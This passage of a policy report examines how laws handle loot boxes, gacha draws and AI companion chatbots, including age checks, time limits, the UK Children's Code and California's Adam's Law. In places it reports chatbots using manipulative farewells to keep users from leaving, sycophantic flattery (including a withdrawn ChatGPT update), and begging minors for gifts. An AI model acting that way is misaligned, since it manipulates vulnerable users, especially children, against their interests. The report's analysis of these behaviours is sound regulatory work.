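The calculation assumes that the odds never change. *Genshin Impact* guarantees a five-star hero within 90 draws, so one would cost at most $225 at this price. Two games that advertise the same 0.6% chance can therefore cost players very different amounts. Players would learn more from a rule requiring companies to state the average and maximum cost in dollars than from a rule about percentages.

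### Brazil's ban for minors

Brazil's 2025 statute on children's online safety, which took effect in March 2026, prohibits loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to be used by them. Publishers can still sell loot boxes in games for adults, so the ban depends on accurate age ratings and on keeping children out of adult games.

In June 2026 a Brazilian court ordered Riot Games to pay about $3 million over loot boxes in *League of Legends*, after a lawsuit claimed they unfairly targeted children (GamerHeadlines' *Brazilian Court Orders Riot To Pay $3 Million Over League Of Legends* (2026)). One payment of that size is weak evidence of whether games across Brazil have changed, and Belgium's experience is a reason to check.

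### The lawsuits against Valve

New York's attorney general sued Valve in February 2026, alleging that loot boxes in *Counter-Strike* and other games are illegal gambling. Players pay $2.49 for a key that opens a box containing a "skin", a decorative item such as a pattern for a weapon. In one box, the chance of getting the rarest type of item is about 0.26%.

The state has a better argument about prizes than earlier plaintiffs did, because Valve runs a marketplace where players sell skins for store credit. The complaint also alleges that Valve tolerated and sometimes supported outside websites that pay cash for them. One skin sold for more than $1 million.

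In May, Valve asked the court to dismiss the case. It compares its boxes to packs of baseball cards and argues that players risk nothing because each receives "exactly what he paid for", one skin per box (Dust2.us). This argument is weak because most skins are worth far less than the key. If receiving a worthless item were enough to remove the risk, a casino could avoid gambling law by giving one to every losing customer.

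The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Players have also sued Valve in Washington State, where the law lets people recover money lost to illegal gambling. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the players may have trouble proving a loss if the court accepts that every box contains something of value.

A victory for New York might not affect many other companies, because most of the state's evidence concerns Valve's resale market. A publisher that locks items to accounts could argue that its loot boxes are different.

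### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. Xiao and Park cite studies that found this link in several parts of the world, among adults and adolescents. Surveys by Western European governments have found that over 20% of teenagers spend money on loot boxes.

Buying loot boxes might cause gambling problems by getting people used to betting. People who already have gambling problems might also be drawn to loot boxes. Or a third factor, such as impulsiveness, could lead to both. All three explanations would produce the same correlation between buying loot boxes and having gambling problems.

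Studies that follow people over time provide somewhat better evidence. In several, young people who bought loot boxes were more likely to be gambling six months later, and spent more on it. But impulsiveness could still cause both, and impulsive teenagers might buy loot boxes first because they are easier to get at 14 than a bet is. If Belgium had enforced its ban, researchers could have compared young Belgians with young people in neighbouring countries.

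Whether loot boxes help to cause problem gambling matters more for some policies than for others. A ban would reduce problem gambling only if they do, but a spending limit would protect people with gambling problems even if those problems came first.

### Gifts and random draws in companion apps

At least one popular companion app, Linky, sells random rewards. Rauh and colleagues found that its users can spend in-app currency on "Gacha games", which draw cards of varying rarity, and they describe these games as explicit gambling mechanisms. All five apps they examined use in-app currencies, which hide the real price of a purchase and can leave users with small balances that encourage them to come back.

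Whether Linky's draws are legally gambling depends on the country. If users can't resell the cards, an American court that followed *Supercell* would find no prize. Belgium's definition would probably cover the draws. New York's might too if the prizes included extra use of the app, since its statute counts the extension of a service or entertainment as "something of value". The Dutch reasoning is harder to apply because Linky keeps its slot-machine games in a separate game centre, which makes them look more like standalone games than EA's packs did.

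A ban on paid random draws would be simple to apply to companion apps, and it would not damage the main product, because a companion can talk to people without selling random draws. But the ban would need careful wording. Xiao and Lund define a loot box as any in-game purchase with a randomised element. In a companion app, that could include every AI-generated picture a user pays for, because image generators' results are also unpredictable. A better definition would cover only draws in which the operator sets the prizes and their odds.

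Gifts are more common than random draws in these apps. Users buy clothes or furniture for the character at a fixed price. Gambling law does not apply because no chance is involved. The risk is that someone spends too much to please a companion. Washington State passed a law in 2026 that bars companion chatbots from asking minors for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship.

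Spending limits would help with both gifts and random draws. China caps minors' spending on online games at 200 yuan (about $28) a month from ages 8 to 15 and at 400 yuan for 16- and 17-year-olds. A companion app could apply similar caps to children and let adults set their own before they start buying. Parental consent also makes sense for these purchases, but the UK audit suggests that companies will not ask for it voluntarily. Prices in real money, as in the *Genshin Impact* settlement, would make both spending limits and parental consent easier to use.

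Odds disclosure would work for Linky's cards but not for its conversations. A conversation has no fixed list of prizes, and the chance of an affectionate reply changes with what the user has just said. An operator could publish how often its chatbot answers a goodbye with a manipulative message. That figure would help a regulator, but a user could not calculate an expected cost from it.

### Whether unpredictable affection works like a slot machine

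Critics sometimes compare a companion chatbot's affection to a slot machine's payouts. The comparison draws on a well-established finding in psychology. Animals rewarded after an unpredictable number of actions tend to respond at a high, steady rate, and they continue for longer once the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. New York's complaint against Valve refers to this effect and to *Counter-Strike*'s spinning wheel and animations that make players feel they nearly won.

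The gambling analogy clearly fits Linky's slot-machine games, and perhaps notifications that arrive at unpredictable times. It fits ordinary conversation less well. Slot machines hold players because the rewards are unpredictable, but companion chatbots are usually affectionate all the time, and sycophancy makes them more so. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people kept talking because they were curious about a promised message, which is more like a cliffhanger than a random reward.

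Some rewards in a conversation may still be unpredictable. A companion that occasionally recalls a small detail from days earlier could be harder to stop using than one that does so in every reply. Rauh and colleagues did not test how users respond to such designs, so their audit does not show whether this is true.

To support the claim, researchers would first need chat records showing that the rewards vary. They could then randomly assign adults to different versions of one companion. One version would be warm in every reply, while others would be warm only some of the time, equally often on average but on a predictable or a random schedule. If the analogy holds, people with the random version should come back more often over several weeks and take longer to give up once the warmth stops.

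Operators could run this experiment more easily than universities, and some may already have relevant results from testing their products. But people also return to things they enjoy, so a regulator would still need evidence of harm, such as lost sleep, unwanted spending or repeated failed attempts to cut down.

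## Notices, time limits and age checks

Lawmakers can require a label, set time limits or keep children out without first settling whether a chatbot's affection works like a slot machine. These measures do not regulate the conversation itself, so they are easier to write into law and to check. An inspector can open an app and see whether a notice appears, or keep chatting and see whether the app stops after an hour.

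### What operators must tell users

New York's 2025 law requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need to give the opening notice only once a day. If the interaction continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies regardless of the user's age.

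California's SB 243 requires less of operators when users are adults. Operators must give a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Someone who has chosen her Replika's hair colour is unlikely to make that mistake, so Replika may not have to give her a notice. Users the operator knows are minors must always get an AI notice, plus a reminder every three hours to take a break (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025).

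Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

| | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Who gets an AI notice | Every user | Known minors, and anyone if a reasonable person would be misled | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious |
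| Reminders | At least every three hours | At least every three hours for known minors | No fixed interval |
| Sanction | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Lawsuits by injured people for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The three-hour interval is long for this product. Character.AI's users typically spend two hours a day chatting, and someone who did all of it in one sitting would still never see a reminder.

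The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are more demanding, although they do not bind courts. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is enough for most chatbots, but periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" where users may form emotional attachments, for example with AI companions. A line in the terms and conditions does not count as notice. The Commission also expects a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is, so a role-play character could not insist that it is human.

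The same guidelines warn about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a notice that appears too often. The Commission leaves companies to find an interval short enough to keep users informed but not so short that they stop reading.

### Whether a label weakens attachment

An AI label matters to someone who would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, the AI created more closeness than humans did only when the researchers presented it as human. Participants' feelings of closeness rose by an average of 1.16 points with the AI presented as human and 1.10 with real people. In more personal conversations, the increases were 1.33 and 1.07.

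That is good evidence for requiring a notice on a dating site where some profiles are chatbots. It is less relevant to Replika, whose users already know they are talking to an AI because they downloaded the app to have an AI companion.

Knowing that a companion is an AI does not seem to prevent attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. Participants knew it was an AI, but the more relationship-seeking versions still increased every measure of attachment, including sadness when the conversations ended and the wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so a chatbot designed to seek as much closeness as possible may produce less attachment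 than a more restrained one.

Over the weeks of the experiment, people enjoyed the conversations less but grew more attached. This resembles a habit that continues after the enjoyment fades, although the researchers point out that novelty also fades in healthy human relationships.

Interviews suggest that knowing one is talking to an AI can be painful. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because she seemed to have no one else. She already knew it was an AI, and a pop-up would have reminded her of what made her sad.

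Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo made a similar argument in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. They expect the risk to be highest when someone has turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, and lower in less emotional conversations. Their hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it, and they call for more research on how to deliver reminders.

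*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on humanlike chatbots, also says that a single disclosure may not prevent attachment. It suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do harm. An experiment could settle this disagreement by randomly varying when the reminder appears. Until someone runs it, a notice at the start of a session is the safer choice, because it informs anyone who is confused without interrupting a person in distress.

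Gambling research gives some idea of what to expect from break reminders. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied pop-ups that an online casino showed to people who had played 1,000 slot-machine games in a row. With a plain message, 0.67% of sessions ended at the pop-up. A message that also told players how few people gamble for that long roughly doubled the figure to 1.39%, but nearly 99% of sessions still continued. Companion users may respond differently, but ChatGPT's break prompt has a large button for continuing and doesn't seem designed to test whether they do.

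### Gaming curfews in China and South Korea

Time limits do not rely on the user's willingness to stop. China has the longest experience with them. In 2019 it restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am.

David Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested whether the limits reduced heavy play in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using records of more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion Chinese accounts. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days of a week. Accounts were about 14% more likely to meet that definition in a given week after the rules took effect.

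The records did not show players' ages, so a rise in play among adults could have hidden a fall among children. They also came from games built with one company's software, and the developers of those games may have ignored the rules more often than large companies such as Tencent did. The study is strong evidence that a national limit failed to reduce heavy play across a large part of the market, but it cannot show how children behaved in games that enforced the limit.

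In 2021 China cut minors' online gaming allowance to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent reported that minors' share of the time spent on its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. A drop that large probably reflects some real change, but Tencent identifies minors by their registered identity, so its figures exclude those who play on an adult's account.

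South Korea's gentler "shutdown law" required companies, from November 2011, to block under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 am. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) estimated that the law gave adolescents about a minute and a half of extra sleep. Children could get around it by logging in with a parent's identity number or by playing mobile games, which the law didn't cover.

As a side effect, the law also made *Minecraft*, a building game popular with young children, adults-only in South Korea in 2021, because Microsoft's new account system could not block only children at night. The government announced that August that it would repeal the law, and the ban ended on January 1, 2022. The government kept a scheme that lets families ask a game company to block a child's account at hours they choose.

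### California's one-hour and two-hour limits

California's version, part of Adam's Law, applies from July 1, 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets two default limits for users under 18. A child can spend up to one hour in a single continuous session with a companion chatbot and up to two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. A parent with a linked account can change either limit. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

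The session limit is loosely drafted. The statute does not say how long a child has to stay away before a new session begins, so an operator could arguably let her back in after a minute. It also refers to a session with "a companion chatbot", so on a platform with thousands of characters she might open another one. Switching characters would not get her around the daily limit, which adds up time across all the operator's chatbots.

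The rule does not add up time across companies. A 14-year-old could use ChatGPT for two hours, Gemini for two more and then a companion app, and none of the three operators would have broken it. China's 2021 limit avoids this problem by making every game available only during the same hour, so a child can't get more time by switching games.

California could copy that approach with a fixed evening window, but children also use these products for homework. ChatGPT very probably meets the state's definition of a companion chatbot, so time spent on homework with it already counts towards the two hours. A shared counter across companies would be more flexible, but it would create a central record of which chatbots each child uses and for how long. It would be better to count on the phone. Apple and Google already offer parents screen-time tools that cover several apps, and a phone can add up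 the time without sharing a child's use of one company's chatbot with another.

The limits may help even if some children get round them. A lonely teenager who has spent months talking to one character may not want to switch to a new one on another app. That attachment worries regulators, but it would also make a per-company limit work better for chatbots than for games, at least for the heaviest users. No study appears to have tested this yet.

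### A gap from January to June 2027

Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with stricter ones, but the old duties end before the new ones begin. The deletion has no delayed date, so it takes effect with the statute on January 1, 2027. The sections containing the new protections become operative on July 1.

| Protection for a user known to be a minor | Until December 31, 2026 | January 1 to June 30, 2027 | From July 1, 2027 |
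|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Always | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always, with periodic reinforcement |
| Break reminder | At least every three hours | None required | Usage reminders, with no fixed interval |
| Measures against sexually explicit images | Required | Not required by the chatbot statutes | Required, in broader terms |
| Time limits | None | None | One hour a session, two hours a day |
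| Suicide-prevention protocol | Required | Required | Required, with added duties for children |

The statute's plain wording therefore leaves a six-month gap between the repeal and the new obligations. Eichen and Leong give the same dates but don't discuss what happens in between.

The gap is odder because the age-check duty also has no delayed date. From January, operators must find out which users are children or apply the child protections to everyone, but those protections will not be in force for the first six months. The gap looks like a drafting mistake. SB 300, a separate bill by the same senator, would have kept the old duties and tightened the one on sexual material, but according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), it went to the Assembly's inactive file on August 30, 2026.

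The practical effect may be small. Operators have already built the reminders and would gain little by removing them for half a year, and criminal law on child sexual abuse material still applies. New York's newest law also takes effect on January 1, and a company that has to protect children there may not treat Californians differently. But if an operator switched off its break reminders and a child came to harm as a result in March 2027, the child's parent could not sue over the missing reminder under SB 243. The Legislature could fix this with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote.

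### Ways of checking age

All the rules for minors depend on knowing which users are minors. Each method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child, known as age assurance, trades accuracy against privacy.

| Method | How it goes wrong | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared age | Children enter a false birthdate | Almost nothing |
| Estimation from a face | The estimate is often several years out | A selfie or video |
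| Estimation from behaviour | An adult may write or keep hours like a teenager | Analysis of chats and habits |
| Identity document | Children borrow documents, and some adults have none | Name, birthdate and a copy of the document |
| Device or app-store signal | Someone enters the wrong age at set-up, or a family shares a tablet | An age bracket |

Age checks that rely on users to state their own age often fail. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an account that listed them as adults.

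Estimating age from a face works much better, but it can't reliably tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms in 2024, the best was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 years. An operator that admitted anyone the algorithm judged to be 18 or older would then let in about 30% of 16-year-olds.

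Operators can reduce this by requiring a higher estimated age. With a threshold of 25, only about 1% of 16-year-olds would pass, but roughly 90% of 20-year-olds would fail and have to prove their age some other way. These are rough figures, and companies that sell the technology report smaller errors for teenagers. The trade-off remains at any error rate, though, and mostly burdens young adults.

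Behavioural age estimation lets most users avoid a scan. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is active. Adults misclassified as under 18 can correct the error with a selfie. Conversations with companion chatbots can be especially revealing of age (mentioning a chemistry teacher, for example, suggests that the user is still at school), but using them for this purpose means analysing the most private data the operator holds.

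California relies mainly on age signals from operating systems. Eichen and Leong explain that a separate statute requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account set-up and pass apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The chatbot operator therefore learns the user's bracket without seeing a face or a passport. When the signal is unavailable, as on the web, the operator must meet a standard that the attorney general is still finalising. The draft rejects self-declaration but accepts facial estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

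This is somewhat inconsistent, because the statute does not require anyone to verify the age entered on the device. The signal is therefore also a declaration, made once to Apple or Google instead of to each app. It should still be more reliable than a birthdate box, because parents often set up a young child's phone and have no reason to lie. It will be least reliable for a 16-year-old who bought her own phone.

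An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's protections. Few companion app operators will want to, because they would have to switch off memory, cap everyone at two hours a day and remove romance.

### The Replika fine in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika in 2023 over its missing age check. On February 2 it ordered Luka, the app's operator, to stop processing Italian users' data. Luka said that minors could not use Replika, but the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. It did not block users who said they were under age.

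The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had given them an inadequate privacy notice and had no age verification at the time of the order. Luka had since added age checks, but the Garante still considered them deficient. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

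The Garante's fine took more than two years, but its order to stop processing personal data came first and did not require proof that Replika had manipulated or injured anyone. The Garante needed to show only that Luka could not justify its use of the data and was doing nothing to keep children out. American consumer protection agencies generally have to go to court for such an order. But the Garante's decision did not address what Replika says to a lonely adult who has agreed to the data processing, and Luka could have offered much the same companion by establishing a valid legal basis, giving proper notice and using a working age check.

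### Character.AI shuts minors out

Character.AI went further than any of these laws required. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Before that date it limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit, so that they would not suddenly lose their characters. It also introduced its own age-estimation model and used an outside company, Persona, to check selfies or documents when needed.

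A ban like this is hard to verify because it depends on the operator recognising which users are minors. The states doubt that Character.AI recognised all of them, and the company has not published an error rate that would let outsiders judge.

Adam's Law now gives other operators a legal reason to follow. Eichen and Leong note that a company that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. It is exempt from the risk assessments, time limits and parental controls. For a small companion app, excluding children will usually be cheaper than making the product safe for them, and the children it fails to identify will then use a version designed for adults.

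### Age checks under the UK Online Safety Act

Britain has tried age checks on a much larger scale. Since July 25, 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children away from it with "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom accepts facial age estimation, photo identification and several other methods, but not a box that users tick to say they are 18.

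Many large services complied, and many users tried to get around the checks. Proton, which sells a VPN, reported that British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% within hours of the deadline. Visits to Pornhub from the UK fell by nearly half in about two weeks, according to the analytics company Similarweb. Some of the lost visitors will have been children whom the check stopped. Others were adults who refused to show their faces, moved to a site that ignored the law, or used a VPN and so no longer appeared to be in Britain. The traffic figures don't show how many visitors were in each group.

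In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. A similar leak from a companion app could link a user's passport to a record of their sexual role-play. Operators can limit the damage by having a separate company check the document, tell them only whether the user is old enough, and delete the image.

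The Act covers platforms where users share characters they have made, and chatbots that generate pornography. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, had adequate age checks for pornographic content. But a private conversation with an operator's own character can fall outside most of the Act's duties if it is emotionally intense but not sexual. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would not cover a chatbot telling a 15-year-old not to leave a conversation, because that is not illegal content.

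## Children's design codes: risk assessments, defaults and audits

Data protection law covers many of the private conversations that the Online Safety Act does not. A companion chatbot processes whatever a child tells it, so its operator must handle that information fairly even if the conversation contains nothing illegal. The UK's Children's Code turns this general duty into design standards, and California's Adam's Law does something similar for chatbots.

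### How the Children's Code works

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the Code under a 2018 statute. The Code's standards have applied since September 2021. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), but the old name is still in common use.

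The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) explains that the regulator and the courts must take the Code into account when they decide whether a company has used children's data lawfully. The Code is not a separate law, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it obeyed data protection law. The maximum fine for breaking that law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Stevens & Bolton describes the Code as the ICO's main way of assessing compliance in practice.

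The Code applies to any online service that under-18s in the UK are likely to use, including services designed for adults. It could cover Replika even though the operator says the app is not for minors. Companies must either establish users' ages with reasonable certainty or apply the standards to everyone.

The most general of the 15 standards makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in design, a phrase from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Companies can still pursue their commercial interests. The standard is hard to apply to a companion chatbot because the same chatbot might comfort a lonely 15-year-old and also keep her up until 2 am.

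Another standard requires a data protection impact assessment. Before a company starts a risky use of personal data, it must describe that use, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks to users and set out its safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the company must consult the ICO before going ahead.

The standards on default settings are much more specific. Privacy settings must be high from the start, with location sharing and profiling off, unless the company has a compelling reason to do otherwise.

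Companies also may not nudge children into weakening these protections or handing over unnecessary data. The ICO's *Nudge techniques* gives the example of a large green "yes" button beside a small-print "no". It also warns against exploiting "human affirmation needs", which companion chatbots do constantly. But the standard covers only nudges that affect privacy choices or encourage children to lie about their age. It might bar a companion from coaxing a child into describing her parents' divorce, but not from begging her to stay logged on.

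The standard on detrimental uses of data comes closer to prohibiting manipulative farewells. Under the ICO's guidance on this standard, services should present the option to continue neutrally, without suggesting that children will lose out if they stop. A farewell such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" does suggest this. However, the standard applies only to uses of personal data, and a stock message sent to every user may not involve any. The ICO does not appear to have fined a company for this kind of message.

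### What platforms changed

Several large platforms changed their defaults in the weeks before the Code's September 2021 deadline. Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 pm. The timing suggests the Code had some influence. But the companies made many of these changes worldwide, and American politicians were also pressing them to protect children at the time.

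In April 2024 the ICO began a programme to improve compliance among social media and video platforms. Its review of the first year, *Children's code strategy* (2025), reports that the regulator engaged with 32 platforms and that eight made changes, affecting at least 747,000 children. That is about 6% of British children aged 3 to 17, although the figure may count some children more than once.

The evidence that the ICO caused these changes is limited. Its staff were "relatively confident" that most of the changes were at least partly due to the programme. Of the three platforms the reviewers interviewed, two confirmed that the programme had contributed to changes they made, and the third said the prospect of enforcement had influenced a decision. But the reviewers worked for the ICO, and a company has little reason to tell its regulator that it would have made the changes anyway.

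The reported reach had grown to close to 5 million child users by August 2026, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). The ICO's influence has become harder to isolate, though, because the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. 5Rights Foundation's *UK's Protection of Children Code* cites research that found stronger default protections at some companies under the newer rules, but describes progress as uneven.

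Many of the changes the ICO can cite involve defaults. The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), for example, mentions better default privacy settings on Twitch, Viber and Hoop. Defaults also tend to last, especially when children can't change them alone. Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds with Instagram teen accounts had kept the restrictions, which they need a parent's permission to loosen.

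### The fines

| Company | Main failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Used under-13s' data without parental consent from 2018 to 2020 | £12.7 million fine in April 2023, which TikTok agreed to pay in September 2026 |
| MediaLab, owner of Imgur | No age checks, parental consent or impact assessment | £247,590 fine in February 2026 |
| Reddit | No reliable age checks, and no impact assessment for children before January 2025 | £14.47 million fine in February 2026, final in December |

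TikTok delayed payment by arguing that its users' videos were a form of artistic expression, which data protection law partly exempts. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in August 2026. TikTok then dropped its appeal, but according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026), it still disagreed with the decision and said it did not reflect current safety measures. TikTok's violations ended before the Code took effect, and the case took six more years to finish.

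The Reddit case was faster. Reddit banned under-13s in its terms of service but did little to keep them out, and it let older teenagers use the site without assessing the risks to them. The ICO fined the company £14.47m, roughly 1.5% of its 2024 revenue. Reddit abandoned its appeal about three months before the hearing (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

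MediaLab's failures were the most basic. SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children's privacy failures* says the company had taken no steps to check ages. Its site Imgur had already blocked British users in September 2025, so the case did not produce a safer version of the site for British children.

The ICO could prove the cases behind these fines by showing that a company had no parental consent, age check or impact assessment. None of the fines concerned persuasive design. In March 2025 the ICO opened a more ambitious investigation into how TikTok uses 13- to 17-year-olds' data to recommend videos. This is closer to the problem of companion chatbots because it concerns a product that adapts to what keeps a particular teenager watching. The investigation does not appear to have produced a decision.

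### Snap's five risk assessments

The ICO has examined one chatbot in detail, Snapchat's My AI, which a Snap document called an "AI best friend". Snap released My AI to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to everyone in April. Teenagers made up about 25% of Snap's British subscribers in March, but about 35% of the chatbot's daily users before the wider release.

Snap had written an impact assessment before the launch. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap rated harm to 13- to 17-year-olds in that assessment as "probable" and "significant", recorded the risk remaining after safeguards as high, and marked that risk as "accepted". Three revised versions contained the same ratings. If those ratings were correct, Snap should have consulted the ICO, but it had not.

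In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law and proposed an order that would have suspended My AI in the UK until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Snap replied that it had written "high" by mistake and meant "medium". An executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO accepted the explanation but noted that Snap had made the same error four times in a process the company described as rigorous.

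Snap's fifth assessment was far more thorough. In it, Snap identified seven risks, including that teenagers might rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. For each risk, the company explained how likely and severe it was, what it was doing about it and which alternatives it had rejected. The ICO found that the assessment complied with the law and closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

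The chatbot itself changed only slightly. Snap restored a warning against sharing sensitive information that it had removed from the opening notice earlier in 2023. It also let parents turn off My AI on their teenager's account. Previously, they could only see whether the teenager was using it.

The ICO (2024) called its investigation a "warning shot for industry", but it judged only whether Snap's assessment was adequate. It made no finding on whether Snap's wider use of the data was lawful, or whether My AI encouraged teenagers to depend on it.

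### Europe's guidelines and America's consent rule

The EU has guidelines that resemble the Children's Code. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to do this. They recommend making minors' accounts private and turning off push notifications, autoplay and "streaks" by default. They also call for safeguards around chatbots built into platforms. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with Article 28.

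They suit My AI better than they suit Replika, which probably does not count as an online platform under the Act. Article 28 also exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of at most €10 million, and many companion apps come from companies that small.

American federal law relies on parental consent. Services that are aimed at children under 13, or know they have users that young, must get a parent's permission before collecting their data. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok, alleging that it had knowingly let under-13s open ordinary accounts and had failed to delete their data when parents asked. TikTok settled in 2026. Its predecessor, Musical.ly, had paid $5.7 million over similar claims in 2019, but that settlement evidently did not fix the problem. The law does not protect a 14-year-old, and it does not restrict how a companion chatbot treats a younger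 child once a parent has agreed.

### Adam's Law

California first copied the British approach in a 2022 statute on online services, but federal courts have issued injunctions against it. Adam's Law, which covers only companion chatbots, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the state Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

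From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children must assess the risks to them before it releases a chatbot or substantially modifies one. The text on GovBuddy lists four kinds of harm to evaluate:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

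The operator must describe its tests and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must also explain why it ran no tests of its own.

Linking assessments to updates makes sense for chatbots because an update can suddenly change how they behave. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. But the operator decides whether a change is substantial enough to require a new assessment. It also chooses the tests and does not have to publish the assessment or routinely send it to the state. The public gets only a "high-level description" of the operator's safeguards.

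An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to consider data from actual use and how risks differ by age, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final text mentions neither. This is a significant loss because some problems, such as dependence, may appear only after a child has used a chatbot for weeks.

### Memory, notifications and parental controls

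The default settings change the product more directly. They bar the chatbot from using earlier conversations in later ones and from sending push notifications, so it cannot remind a 14-year-old of what she confided last week or send her "I miss you" during a maths lesson. As with the time limits, only a parent can change these settings.

The memory rule has two weaknesses. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator can leave memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from undermining its other safety measures. The rule also restricts only how the chatbot uses past conversations, so an operator can keep them, although it may not sell a child's personal information. The July version of the bill would have set chatbots to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why deletion would have been safer.

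The defaults don't depend on parents taking action, which is a strength because few parents use controls they have to set up. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users had accounts linked to a parent's.

Operators must also promote parental controls, and by 2028 they must test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features. Operators may be keen to promote these controls, because a parent who links an account can also turn memory and notifications back on.

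Adam's Law bans dark patterns only in "interface designs related to features and controls" that the law requires. An operator may not hide the parental controls or make memory misleadingly easy to turn on. The ban doesn't cover a chatbot's pleas to a child who wants to leave, and a separate list of behaviours governs what the chatbot says in conversation. The law's definition of a dark pattern is broader than the ban. It covers any "design choice" that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, so it could include a manipulative farewell, whereas the definition in California's privacy statute is limited to interfaces.

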